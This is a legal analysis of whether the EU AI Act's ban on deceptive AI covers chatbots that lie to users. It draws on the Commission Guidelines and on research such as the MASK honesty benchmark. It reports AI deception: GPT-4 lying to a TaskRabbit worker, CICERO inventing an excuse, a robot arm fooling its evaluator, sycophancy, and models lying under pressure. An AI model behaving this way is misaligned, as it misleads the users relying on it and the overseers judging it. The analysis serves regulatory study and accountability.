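# Does the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative and deceptive AI cover a model that lies to its users?

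## What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits and whom it binds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet a list of requirements. Article 5 bans practices the legislators thought unacceptable. The first of these bans, Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation and deception. It raises the question of whether anyone has broken the Act in the everyday case where a chatbot tells a user something false and the user acts on it.

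A lie to users is not enough on its own to breach Article 5(1)(a). The article prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that "deploys" either subliminal techniques, which a person does not consciously notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" the behaviour of one or more people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must do so in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm.

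The fullest official reading of this long sentence is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), usually called the Guidelines. The Commission splits the provision into four conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
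3. The technique aims at a material distortion of how a person or a group behaves, or has that effect.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

The ban applies only if all four conditions hold. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the same four conditions.

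Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly assures a customer that the state deposit guarantee covers a bond fund. If she would have bought the fund anyway, the answer has not changed her decision. If she moves fifty euros into it and moves them back a week later, she has hardly suffered significant harm. If she puts her savings into the fund because of the answer and loses them, both the distortion and the harm look clear, and the question becomes whether a wrong answer from a chatbot is a deceptive technique that the system "deploys". An authority need not wait for the loss, since harm that is reasonably likely is enough.

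### Providers and deployers

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids acts by people and organisations, so a chatbot itself cannot breach it. The European Commission concentrates on two groups, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, meaning it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. One company can be both, for instance when it builds a chatbot and then runs it.

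In the bank example, the software company that built and sells the chatbot is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. If the bank commissioned the chatbot and launched it under its own brand, the bank also fits the definition of a provider. The clerk who looks after the chatbot is neither, because employees who act within their employer's procedures and under its control do not count as deployers.

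A customer who asks a chatbot a question at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. This exclusion covers only the private user, so the provider of a chatbot meant for private use is still bound. The European Commission does not treat criminal activity as purely personal, so a fraudster who uses a chatbot to deceive victims cannot rely on the exclusion. When an employee at work trusts a false answer from the company's AI assistant, the employer is the deployer, because the employee is using the system under its authority.

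The Act applies to providers outside the Union if they place a system on the Union market or put it into service in the Union. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output in the Union.

The three acts that make up the market condition are also broad. Placing on the market means making a system available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. This covers any channel, such as a cloud service, a download, a physical product containing the system, or an application programming interface (API), through which other software calls the system. A free chatbot on a website therefore counts. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

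The Act does not define "use". The European Commission reads it broadly, to cover use at any time after a system's release and any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, even if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A contract clause does not exempt the deployer from the prohibitions. In the Commission's example, the ban on inferring workers' emotions still applies to an employer who uses an AI system for this purpose, although the provider's terms of use exclude it.

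Developers who release AI systems under free and open-source licences are exempt from much of the Act, but the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5.

### A system, not a sentence

The ban applies to an "AI system". *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, divides the legal definition into seven elements. The system runs on a machine, works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after its release. It has stated or implicit objectives, draws inferences from its inputs, and produces outputs, which can affect physical or virtual surroundings. A chatbot easily meets this definition. The language model is only one component of the chatbot, which also has an interface, standing instructions from the company, filters and warnings. All of these affect whether the system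 deceives.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits the release or use of certain AI systems, and the Act contains no offence of making a false statement. An authority that received a complaint about a false answer would have to treat it as evidence about the system, and ask what the system does and what its provider and deployer did about it. One victim is enough, however, because the wording covers distorting the behaviour of "a person". A single conversation can therefore supply both the decision and the harm.

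The European Commission expects a system to comply throughout its life, with monitoring and updates. If a chatbot begins to mislead people after an update, its provider cannot defend itself by saying that the first version was harmless. The Commission divides the work according to who in the supply chain is best placed to take each measure. The bank in the example controls where the chatbot appears and which questions it invites, but it probably cannot retrain the model.

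### What the Commission expects of general-purpose chatbots

The European Commission applies the Article 5 prohibitions to any AI system, with or without a specific intended purpose. Article 5(1)(a) can therefore apply to general-purpose systems, which include most chatbots, as well as to products built to manipulate, even though no provider's documentation lists deception as a purpose. The Commission bases the provider's share of the responsibility on the wording of Article 5, which forbids placing certain systems on the market as well as using them, so the provider has a duty before anyone uses the system.

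Paragraph 40 of the February 2025 text sets out that duty in detail. Providers should not release systems, including general-purpose ones, if it is "reasonably likely" that the systems will behave in a way Article 5 prohibits or that someone will directly use them in such a way. They should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour and misuse, as far as those safeguards are feasible and proportionate. Their terms of use should rule out prohibited practices, and their instructions should give deployers appropriate information, including on human oversight. Deployers should not bypass a provider's safeguards.

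The European Commission gives the example of a general-purpose AI system used as a chatbot. It writes that such a system could deploy manipulative and deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, and that its provider should take measures before release. It suggests safe and ethical design, technical and other safeguards, restrictions of use, transparency and user control, and appropriate information in the instructions.

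The stated aim of the measures is that the chatbot should not cause significant harm, which falls well short of a duty to make it truthful. The paragraph sets no rate of accuracy. Still, a disclaimer in the terms of use would probably not be enough. The Commission accepts that some providers can do little beyond giving instructions and restricting use, because they cannot know the setting in which a customer will use the system. But it limits this point to bans that depend on a very specific purpose, such as the one on inferring emotions at work. It identifies these as points (d) to (h) of Article 5(1), which leaves out the ban on deception in point (a). A chatbot's provider can test before release how the chatbot answers questions about money or medicine, whoever the customer may be.

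### Research and testing before release

The AI Act follows the logic of product law and largely exempts research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. The European Commission applies both exclusions to deception, so developers may experiment with techniques that would look manipulative in a consumer product, and researchers may study how people respond to deceptive stimuli from an AI system. A company whose unreleased model lies in an internal test has therefore not breached Article 5(1)(a).

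The research exclusion in Article 2(8) ends once the company releases the resulting system, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation. A firm that tries out an unfinished chatbot on members of the public should therefore not count on it. The Act has special rules for real-world tests, which require the participants' free and informed consent, among other things, but these rules do not lift the ban. Article 60, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows real-world tests of high-risk systems "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5".

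### How much weight the Guidelines carry

Much of this detail comes from the European Commission's reading of the Act, not the Act itself. The Act obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on the prohibited practices, but the Commission acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It adds that its examples are indicative, because each case needs its own assessment. The Guidelines will still matter a good deal in practice, because the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the Act and asks those authorities to draw on them so that similar cases are decided alike across the Union. A company that loses such a case can still argue in court that the Commission misread the law.

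In paragraph 57, the European Commission states that the scope of the prohibitions "should be interpreted narrowly", because violations interfere the most with the freedoms of others and give rise to the highest fines. The reason about fines makes sense, since a company facing the heaviest penalty in the Act should be able to tell in advance what the Act forbids. The reason about freedoms is harder to understand, because grave damage to people's freedoms seems to justify banning a practice rather than reading the ban restrictively. The Commission also departs from a restrictive approach in places, since it gives "use" a broad meaning, as described above, and wants the Act read in the light of fundamental rights. For false statements, the rule will probably work as a tie-breaker. If "deceptive technique" or "significant harm" can be read equally well to include or exclude a chatbot's false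 answer, the Commission's approach favours the provider. The answer may still be unlawful, because other EU law continues to apply to practices that the AI Act does not prohibit.

The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published the Guidelines on 4 February, after approving their content but before formally adopting them. According to heise online's *AI Act in practice*, adoption was to follow translation into all the official languages. The Bundesnetzagentur dates the complete set of language versions to 29 July 2025, the day of formal adoption. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry in an Italian legal database, also places the enactment in July.

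The amending regulation of July 2026, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5 but left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. The new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate material without the consent of the person shown, and AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. No revised edition of the Guidelines appears to have followed. Latvijas Banka, in an overview that takes account of the amendment, still refers readers to the text of February 2025 and notes that this text does not cover the new bans.

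The amendment may also affect how the Act applies to deception. For the two new bans, the European Parliament and Council added a test for providers. Releasing a system is unlawful only if generating the material is its intended purpose, or if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Article 5(1)(a) has no such clause. For now, a provider whose chatbot is accused of deception has only the non-binding Guidelines to support a defence based on its safeguards. The provider could argue that the new clause merely spells out what the Commission had already assumed for deception. An opponent could answer that the legislators were amending Article 5 and added the clause only for the two new bans.

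## The kinds of false statement that models make

The bank's chatbot may have given its wrong answer about the deposit guarantee because the model had the rule wrong. Or the model may have had the rule right but answered falsely, either because the customer was plainly hoping for a yes or because the bank had instructed it to. The customer loses the same savings in each case, but the law may still treat the cases differently, since Article 5(1)(a) prohibits deceptive techniques and some of these causes look much more like a technique than others.

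A false assertion is an untrue statement that a model presents as true, whatever the cause. A lie is a false assertion that conflicts with what the model itself represents as true, as far as anyone can measure that. "Deception" has no agreed meaning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, applies the word to any behaviour that reliably misleads others. The causes it lists include both developers configuring a system to deceive and a model having a wrong picture of the world. Other researchers use the word more narrowly.

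### Six ways to mislead a customer

In the simplest case, the chatbot is mistaken. It has confused bond funds with savings accounts and would give the same wrong answer to anyone who asked. AI researchers call such errors hallucinations, and the European Commission describes them as a technical flaw that the developers did not intend. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) traces them to the fact that language models predict which words are likely to come next, and a likely statement can be false. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it made up a story that he had murdered his children. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight.

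The chatbot lies if the model has the rule right but gives the wrong answer. For example, the model correctly answers no when someone asks neutrally whether the guarantee covers bond funds, but tells a customer yes when it is working as a sales assistant with a target to meet.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The customer writes that she is glad the guarantee covers her fund, and the chatbot agrees. If she had written that she was worried it did not, the chatbot would have agreed with that too. Developers commonly fine-tune models on human ratings of their answers, and critics say this training makes many chatbots people-pleasing. Li and colleagues class sycophancy as a type of hallucination, while other researchers class it as deception. A provider has good reason to call it hallucination, because the Commission treats hallucination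 more leniently. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that developers can readily measure sycophancy from a model's behaviour and can probably reduce it with ordinary training. A provider would therefore find it hard to present sycophancy as an unforeseeable accident.

A deployer can also instruct a model to say something false. The bank might use the system prompt, the standing instructions that customers do not see, to tell the chatbot to describe the fund as guaranteed. If the prompt also contains the fund's true terms, the model contradicts correct information on instruction. If the prompt contains only the false claim, the model may have nothing to indicate that it is false. The bank is then lying but the model is only mistaken, and a test of the model alone would miss the lie.

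Some false statements are about the chatbot itself, such as a claim that it is a human adviser, or that it has checked the fund's prospectus when it has not opened the file. A customer can look up the deposit guarantee, but she usually can't check what the chatbot did. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told a worker on the odd-job platform TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment. After an infrastructure failure took CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, out of a game for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

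*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed defining deception largely in terms of such claims. The proposed definition covered false impressions of a system's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as well as systems that behave differently while someone is monitoring them. The paper also describes a simulated robot arm that learned to hold its hand between the camera and a ball, so that the human judging it thought it had grasped the ball. A system can deceive a user in this way without using words. The final Act does not define "deceptive".

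Finally, the chatbot can mislead without saying anything false. The customer asks whether the fund is safe, and the chatbot replies that the state guarantees deposits at the bank up to 100,000 euros. This is true, but she will probably conclude that the guarantee covers her fund. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, describes a collection of test cases that includes deliberate omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. Such an answer may still matter for the ban, because the European Commission's description of deceptive techniques covers misleading as well as false information.

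### Two definitions of deception

The European Commission writes that AI systems may learn deceptive techniques because these improve their performance, without any human intending it. To support this, it cites *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) by Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, and the 2024 journal version of the survey by Park and colleagues. The two works define deception differently.

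Ward and his co-authors define it for agents in a structural causal game, a diagram of a game in which arrows show what influences what and each player chooses a policy to maximise its expected payoff. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
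2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention here refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, meaning that it would be willing to choose differently if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it chose.

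Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army has a 90 percent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. It either defends its position or retreats, and its enemy sees the move and decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 points if the enemy does not attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

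The army's best policy is to defend every time. The enemy then does best not to attack a defending army, because nine in ten are strong. A weak army scores 2 by defending, whereas an honest retreat would prompt an attack and score only 1. If the enemy were never going to attack, the weak army would retreat and score 3, so it must defend to influence the enemy's decision. It therefore intends the enemy's decision not to attack. The enemy wrongly believes that the army is strong, and the weak army does not believe this itself, so all three conditions hold.

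The test for intention separates aims from side effects. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the insurer paid him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By the same test, a chatbot whose training rewards short answers does not intend to mislead a customer when it cuts a warning for brevity. It would still cut the warning if a longer answer misled her just as much, because the shorter answer earns more reward. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test captures only direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and also includes side effects that are almost certain to follow.

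Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. A system meets this definition if it produces false beliefs in a regular pattern and the pattern results from optimising for something other than truth, such as winning a game, pleasing users or imitating text. An isolated confabulation does not qualify. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals.

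The definitions differ on whether a model deceives when it repeats a popular misconception, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. Park and colleagues include this in their survey of deception, because the false statements follow a pattern that comes from training the model to imitate human text. Under the definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, the model believes the claim if it acts on it consistently and would drop it on seeing that it was false. The third condition then fails, and the model has made an honest mistake. A bank chatbot that had picked up a common confusion about the deposit guarantee from the web would therefore deceive customers under Park and colleagues' definition but not under the other. The Commission cites both works in a single footnote and does not choose between them.

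Park and colleagues also report that models tend to repeat more of these misconceptions when the user appears to be less educated. If a model gives a professor the right answer and a school-leaver the wrong one, the wrong answer is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the model seems to have the right one.

A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), which shares its main title with Park and colleagues' paper, ties deception to outcomes that benefit the system itself. That seems to exclude a falsehood that benefits only the bank, though this depends largely on whether a reward in training counts as a benefit to the system.

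### Can a model lie at all?

According to the traditional definition, a liar says something he believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. Critics object that language models have no beliefs or intentions and so cannot lie. Park and colleagues discuss a strong version of this objection by Emily Bender and colleagues (2021), who described language models as "stochastic parrots" that predict words without understanding them.

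Park and colleagues reply that their definition does not depend on whether models have beliefs, and that models may well have them anyway. Functionalism, a leading view in the philosophy of mind, identifies a mental state by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Many functionalists would see evidence of real beliefs and goals if the best explanation of a model's answers were that it believes one thing and says another to pursue a goal. Others are stricter and require internal representations with particular properties, which researchers may or may not find in language models. Even on the parrot view, some of the words a model predicts lead people to true beliefs and others to false ones, and researchers can test which kind it tends to produce.

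Smith and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. Suppose that models do have beliefs. It can still be very hard to establish what a model believed, and what it was trying to do, in a particular conversation. They give three reasons:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. In the same way, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably carrying out a learned response and has no plan to mislead Alice.
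- The model may be playing a part. Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario, and a model that follows such a prompt may be acting as instructed without trying to make anyone believe anything.
- The prompt may have changed what the model holds true. A model that contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere may then be honest both times.

The philosophical objection matters less for the AI Act than it might seem, because Article 5(1)(a) does not use the word "lie" or require anyone to show that a chatbot has a mind. The practical difficulty is harder to avoid, because an authority that wants to distinguish a lie from an error in the bank's chat records has to find out what the model held true while talking to that customer, which may not be possible from the records alone.

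### How researchers measure lying apart from error

Many tests that developers have presented as tests of honesty measure accuracy instead, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They published 1,000 of its 1,500 examples and kept the other 500 back to detect models that had merely adapted to the test. Each example contains a simple factual proposition, the correct answer, a "pressure prompt" that gives the model an incentive to say something false, and, in most cases, neutral questions about the same fact.

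Applied to the bank's chatbot, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The researchers put the model under pressure, for instance by making it a sales assistant that has to close a deal, and record what it says about the guarantee.
2. In separate conversations they ask it neutrally, three times, whether the guarantee covers bond funds. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. If not, they record that it has no belief on the matter.
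3. A second language model reads all the answers and works out which version of the proposition each one supports. It sets aside vague phrases such as "some people say" as evasive.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. If they conflict, the model has lied. A separate comparison of the belief with the correct answer shows whether the model is accurate.

The method therefore counts a chatbot as inaccurate but honest if it wrongly says yes in every conversation, and as accurate but lying if it says no to a neutral question and yes to the customer. Oddly, it also counts a model with a mistaken belief as lying if pressure pushes it into a statement that happens to be true.

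Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The table gives their results for five of them, in percent. The remaining answers were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
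| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

The figure for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, is low because the model knew so little that it had few beliefs to contradict. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Honesty still fell, though by less, when Ren and colleagues left out the cases in which a model had no belief. A provider therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will lie less. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, but many lies remained.

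The measurements seem fairly sound, though not precise. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4 percent of cases. After GPT-4o had answered, they also removed the pressure and asked it whether it had just lied. Its replies agreed with the benchmark 83.6 percent of the time.

The figures do not show how often chatbots lie to customers in ordinary use, because Ren and colleagues chose situations that invite lying. In some of them the model lies to the user directly. In others it writes something for the user that could deceive someone else, such as a false press statement, which is a different problem from the bank customer's. The benchmark leaves out omissions, so the misleading but true answer about deposits would not count as a lie. Ren and colleagues also built the intent to mislead into the situations and did not check for it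 in each answer. Smith and colleagues doubt that every example shows real deception, since some could be role-play. They note that Ren and colleagues offered the benchmark mainly as a measure of a model's general tendency to lie, which is a safer use than judging a single conversation.

Developers have since used MASK on newer models, with widely varying results. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a Meta model for programming, gives that model an honesty score of around 45 percent, similar to most of the models in the comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3 percent. The report defines the score as the share of honest responses, whereas Ren and colleagues also credit evasive ones in their headline score, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable. Still, such a large gap within one comparison suggests that developers have considerable influence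 over how often their models lie. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) supports this by summarising a 2025 experiment with the MASK method, in which honesty differed considerably between models of similar size and accuracy. Stronger reasoning did not guarantee honesty in that experiment, and may have made more sophisticated deception possible.

A good MASK score may not carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models that process both images and text on MASK and in a game where an impostor must deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty, yet won about as often as the average model as the impostor. Twelve models are too few to show whether the two results are related, and the paper doesn't claim that they are.

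## When a false statement is a "deceptive technique"

The AI Act bans "deceptive techniques" but does not define them. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, comes closest to a definition. It describes techniques that impair a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choice because the person is unaware of them or because being aware of them does not help. The recital does not mention false statements, so it leaves open whether a chatbot's wrong answer about a bond fund qualifies.

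In paragraph 70 of its February 2025 text, the European Commission defines deceptive techniques as those that "involve presenting false or misleading information" with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy, decision-making and free choices.

### What the definition covers

"Presenting" information is a broad term, and a false answer in a chat window is a simple case of it. The European Commission applies the term to chatbots and other AI-generated content, and one of its examples involves a synthetic voice. It adds that failing to label a deep fake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person or event, may also be a deceptive technique. It also includes a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it, which misleads through its behavior even if it states nothing.

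The information must be false or misleading. What the model believed is irrelevant to this requirement, so the definition does not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. The word "misleading" also covers the chatbot's true but evasive answer about deposits. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the Commission points to consumer law, where the Court of Justice has accepted that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

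An authority can rely on either the objective or the effect of deceiving. If the bank told its chatbot to describe the fund as guaranteed, the objective is clear. If nobody wanted to mislead the customer, this part of the definition is still met if she came to believe something false. In paragraph 73, the Commission accepts that the ban may cover deception that no human intended.

Finally, the deception must influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. This excludes false answers that nobody acts on, but probably little else, because someone who bases a decision on an important falsehood has usually lost the informed choice that the ban protects.

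Defining a deceptive technique as just false information that deceives people and changes what they do largely repeats the next condition of Article 5(1)(a), which requires the technique to have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. Under that definition, almost every false statement that meets the condition on behaviour is also a deceptive technique.

The same is true of paragraph 72, where the Commission writes that the ban may cover a chatbot that presents false or misleading information in ways that deceive or aim to deceive people, and that distort their behaviour in ways that would not have occurred without the chatbot. The bank's chatbot fits this description even if its answer was simply a mistake.

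The paragraph adds that the ban may apply "in particular if this has not been visibly disclosed". "This" seems to mean the use of AI, because the preceding paragraph covers labels on chatbots and deep fakes. Separate provisions require those labels, and most of them have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *AI transparency in advertising*, an overview by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. A label works well against a fake video, because viewers who know that a machine made it are unlikely to think it is real. It helps the bank's customer much less, because she knew she was talking to a chatbot and believed it anyway. The Commission accepts in a footnote that people may be deceived despite such notices, and that the ban may then still apply.

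### The passage on hallucination

Right after paragraph 73, the European Commission takes a softer line on hallucination. It writes that a generative AI system that "incidentally" presents false or misleading information "may not be considered" to deploy deceptive techniques, given the limitations and the state of the art of generative AI. This may be so in particular where:

- the provider has properly informed users about the system's limitations;
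- the provider has built in appropriate safeguards to minimise false output;
- the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts, such as health, education or elections, where serious harmful consequences are likely.

"May not" in this exclusion can mean "must not", which would prevent authorities from applying the ban to hallucinations, or "will perhaps not", which would leave them room for judgement. The next sentence says that this "may be the case" in certain circumstances, which only makes sense with the second, weaker meaning. The passage therefore gives a provider a fair chance of escaping the ban but doesn't guarantee it.

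The three circumstances do not all have the same status. "In particular" introduces typical cases, so informing users and building in safeguards are strictly only indications. A provider that did neither could still argue that its system's error was incidental. The point about sensitive contexts follows "provided that", which normally marks a requirement. But that phrase is part of the sentence about typical cases, so a system used in a hospital is not a typical case, but it is not necessarily banned either.

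The Commission is stricter about manipulation. Paragraph 69 excuses a system's incidental manipulation only if the provider has taken suitable measures to prevent and limit any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Since the Commission draws an explicit parallel between manipulation and deception in paragraph 73, an authority could apply the stricter wording to both. A provider would answer that the Commission chose different words for hallucination two pages later. The stricter wording makes more sense where somebody could get seriously hurt, because otherwise a provider could release a chatbot with no safeguards and rely on the word "incidentally".

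If one of the circumstances is missing, the provider has not automatically broken the law, because the Guidelines are not binding and cannot create an offence. The authority then applies the definition and the other conditions of Article 5(1)(a). The provider's argument is weaker, but how much weaker depends on which circumstance is missing.

If the bank advertises its assistant as an expert on all its products and never mentions that it can make errors, customers have less reason to check its answers, and a false one is more likely to deceive them. A notice that the assistant can make errors would help the bank, but perhaps not much. Li and colleagues argue that minimal disclaimers such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" do more to shield companies from liability than to help users judge an answer. The Commission requires that users be "properly" informed, and an authority could well decide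 that a line of small print under a confident answer about the deposit guarantee is not enough.

The standard for safeguards changes over time, because the Commission refers to the state of the art. An error that no provider could prevent in early 2025 may be easy to prevent later, for example by making the chatbot look up the guarantee rules before it answers. A provider that omits a safeguard all its competitors use will struggle to blame the limits of the technology. The adequacy of the safeguards also matters for the condition on harm.

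The list of sensitive contexts is open-ended. Finance is not on it, but a wrong answer from a bank's chatbot can cost people their savings, so the bank should not assume that the passage protects it. A chatbot that helps pupils with spelling works in education, which is on the list, but it is unlikely to do serious harm, so there seems to be no reason to deny it that protection.

The wording also creates a problem when the provider and the deployer are different companies. If a pharmacy connects a general assistant to its website against the provider's instructions, someone has deployed the system in a health context. Under a literal reading, the provider then loses its argument too, which would be harsh. The Commission writes that the ban applies to providers and deployers "each within their respective responsibilities", so an authority should probably hold only the pharmacy responsible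 for that choice.

It is odd that context matters at this stage, because the likelihood of serious harm is a separate condition of Article 5(1)(a), and in other passages the Commission keeps technique and harm apart. For instance, it says that security training that imitates phishing emails uses manipulative and deceptive techniques but falls outside the ban because it causes no significant harm. But in the passage on hallucination, the Commission uses likely harm to help decide whether there is a deceptive technique in the first place, so the same sentence from the same model could be a deceptive technique in a clinic and only an error elsewhere.

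### What "incidentally" could mean

Taken literally, the definition in paragraph 70 covers the bank chatbot's error. The chatbot presented false information, which had the effect of deceiving the customer, who bought the fund. But the passage on hallucination appears to excuse the error.

The Commission writes that deceptive techniques "involve" presenting false information, which does not mean that presenting false information is always a deceptive technique. On this reading, something else must also be present, and an incidental falsehood lacks it. The Commission does not explain what that missing element is. The reading also keeps the requirement of a deceptive technique distinct from the condition on behaviour. It explains the passage better than treating it as an exception added for practical reasons, because the Commission cannot add exceptions to the Act and a court could ignore one.

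Human intent alone cannot determine whether a falsehood is a deceptive technique or merely incidental. Hallucinations are unintended by definition, but so are the learned deceptions that the ban may cover under paragraph 73. If a lack of intent made a falsehood incidental, the ban could never cover a system that had learned to deceive.

"Incidentally" could mean "rarely", which would be easy to measure, but the law would then perversely excuse the errors that users are least likely to catch. Li and colleagues argue that the more accurate a model is, the more people rely on it and the less they check its answers, so the remaining errors do more damage. They regard even an error rate of 0.1 or 0.2 percent as a significant problem in fields such as law and medicine.

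The most convincing test is whether the falsehood serves something that the system's training or instructions favour. This fits the Commission's explanation that systems learn deceptive techniques because deception improves their performance. It also fits the view of Franklin and colleagues, who wanted the law to distinguish systems that manipulate by chance from those that manipulate systematically to bring about some outcome. In their account, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training.

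On this test, the chatbot that has the deposit rule wrong makes an incidental error, because nothing rewarded that particular answer. The sales assistant that has the rule right but answers yes to close the deal does not make an incidental error. Neither does the sycophantic chatbot that agrees with whatever the customer hopes is true, if its training rewarded agreement. Li and colleagues call sycophancy a type of hallucination, but that label would not change the result.

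Under this test, all hallucination could arguably count as a learned technique, which is a weakness. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on human ratings can lead models to give persuasive answers rather than truthful ones. If the raters preferred confident guesses to admissions of ignorance, even an invented fact is partly a result of training. The Commission evidently did not want all hallucination to count, since it mentioned the limitations of generative AI. A general tendency to sound confident is therefore probably not a deceptive technique, but a tendency to mislead people in a particular direction, such as towards buying the fund, probably is.

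A provider cannot settle whether an output is a deceptive technique by calling it a hallucination. Li and colleagues describe reports from users that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, in a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, but Li and colleagues point out that it is hard to rule out that developers meant to influence users commercially. If they did, the recommendation was not incidental, even if the product details were accurate.

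### One false answer or a pattern

A technique is ordinarily a repeatable way of doing something, so an isolated mistake is not one. The verb "deploys" supports this reading, as do the Commission's description of systems that "learn" deceptive techniques and its rule that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly. The ban also concerns whole systems, and one wrong answer in a million is little evidence of how a system behaves. If every false answer counted, every generative AI system would deploy deceptive techniques, because they all sometimes make mistakes. Whether a provider faced the Act's heaviest fine would then depend largely on whether somebody happened to act on a wrong answer and come to harm.

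There are good arguments, however, that a single conversation can involve a deceptive technique. Article 5(1)(a) protects "a person", and it covers harm that has not happened yet. Neither paragraph 70 nor paragraph 72 sets a minimum number of false statements. Suppose the chatbot misstates the deposit rule, invents a source when the customer has doubts, and then assures her that it has checked with head office. It has deceived only one person, but in several ways that support each other. The Commission warns that a combination of manipulation and deception can make people less likely to question what they hear.

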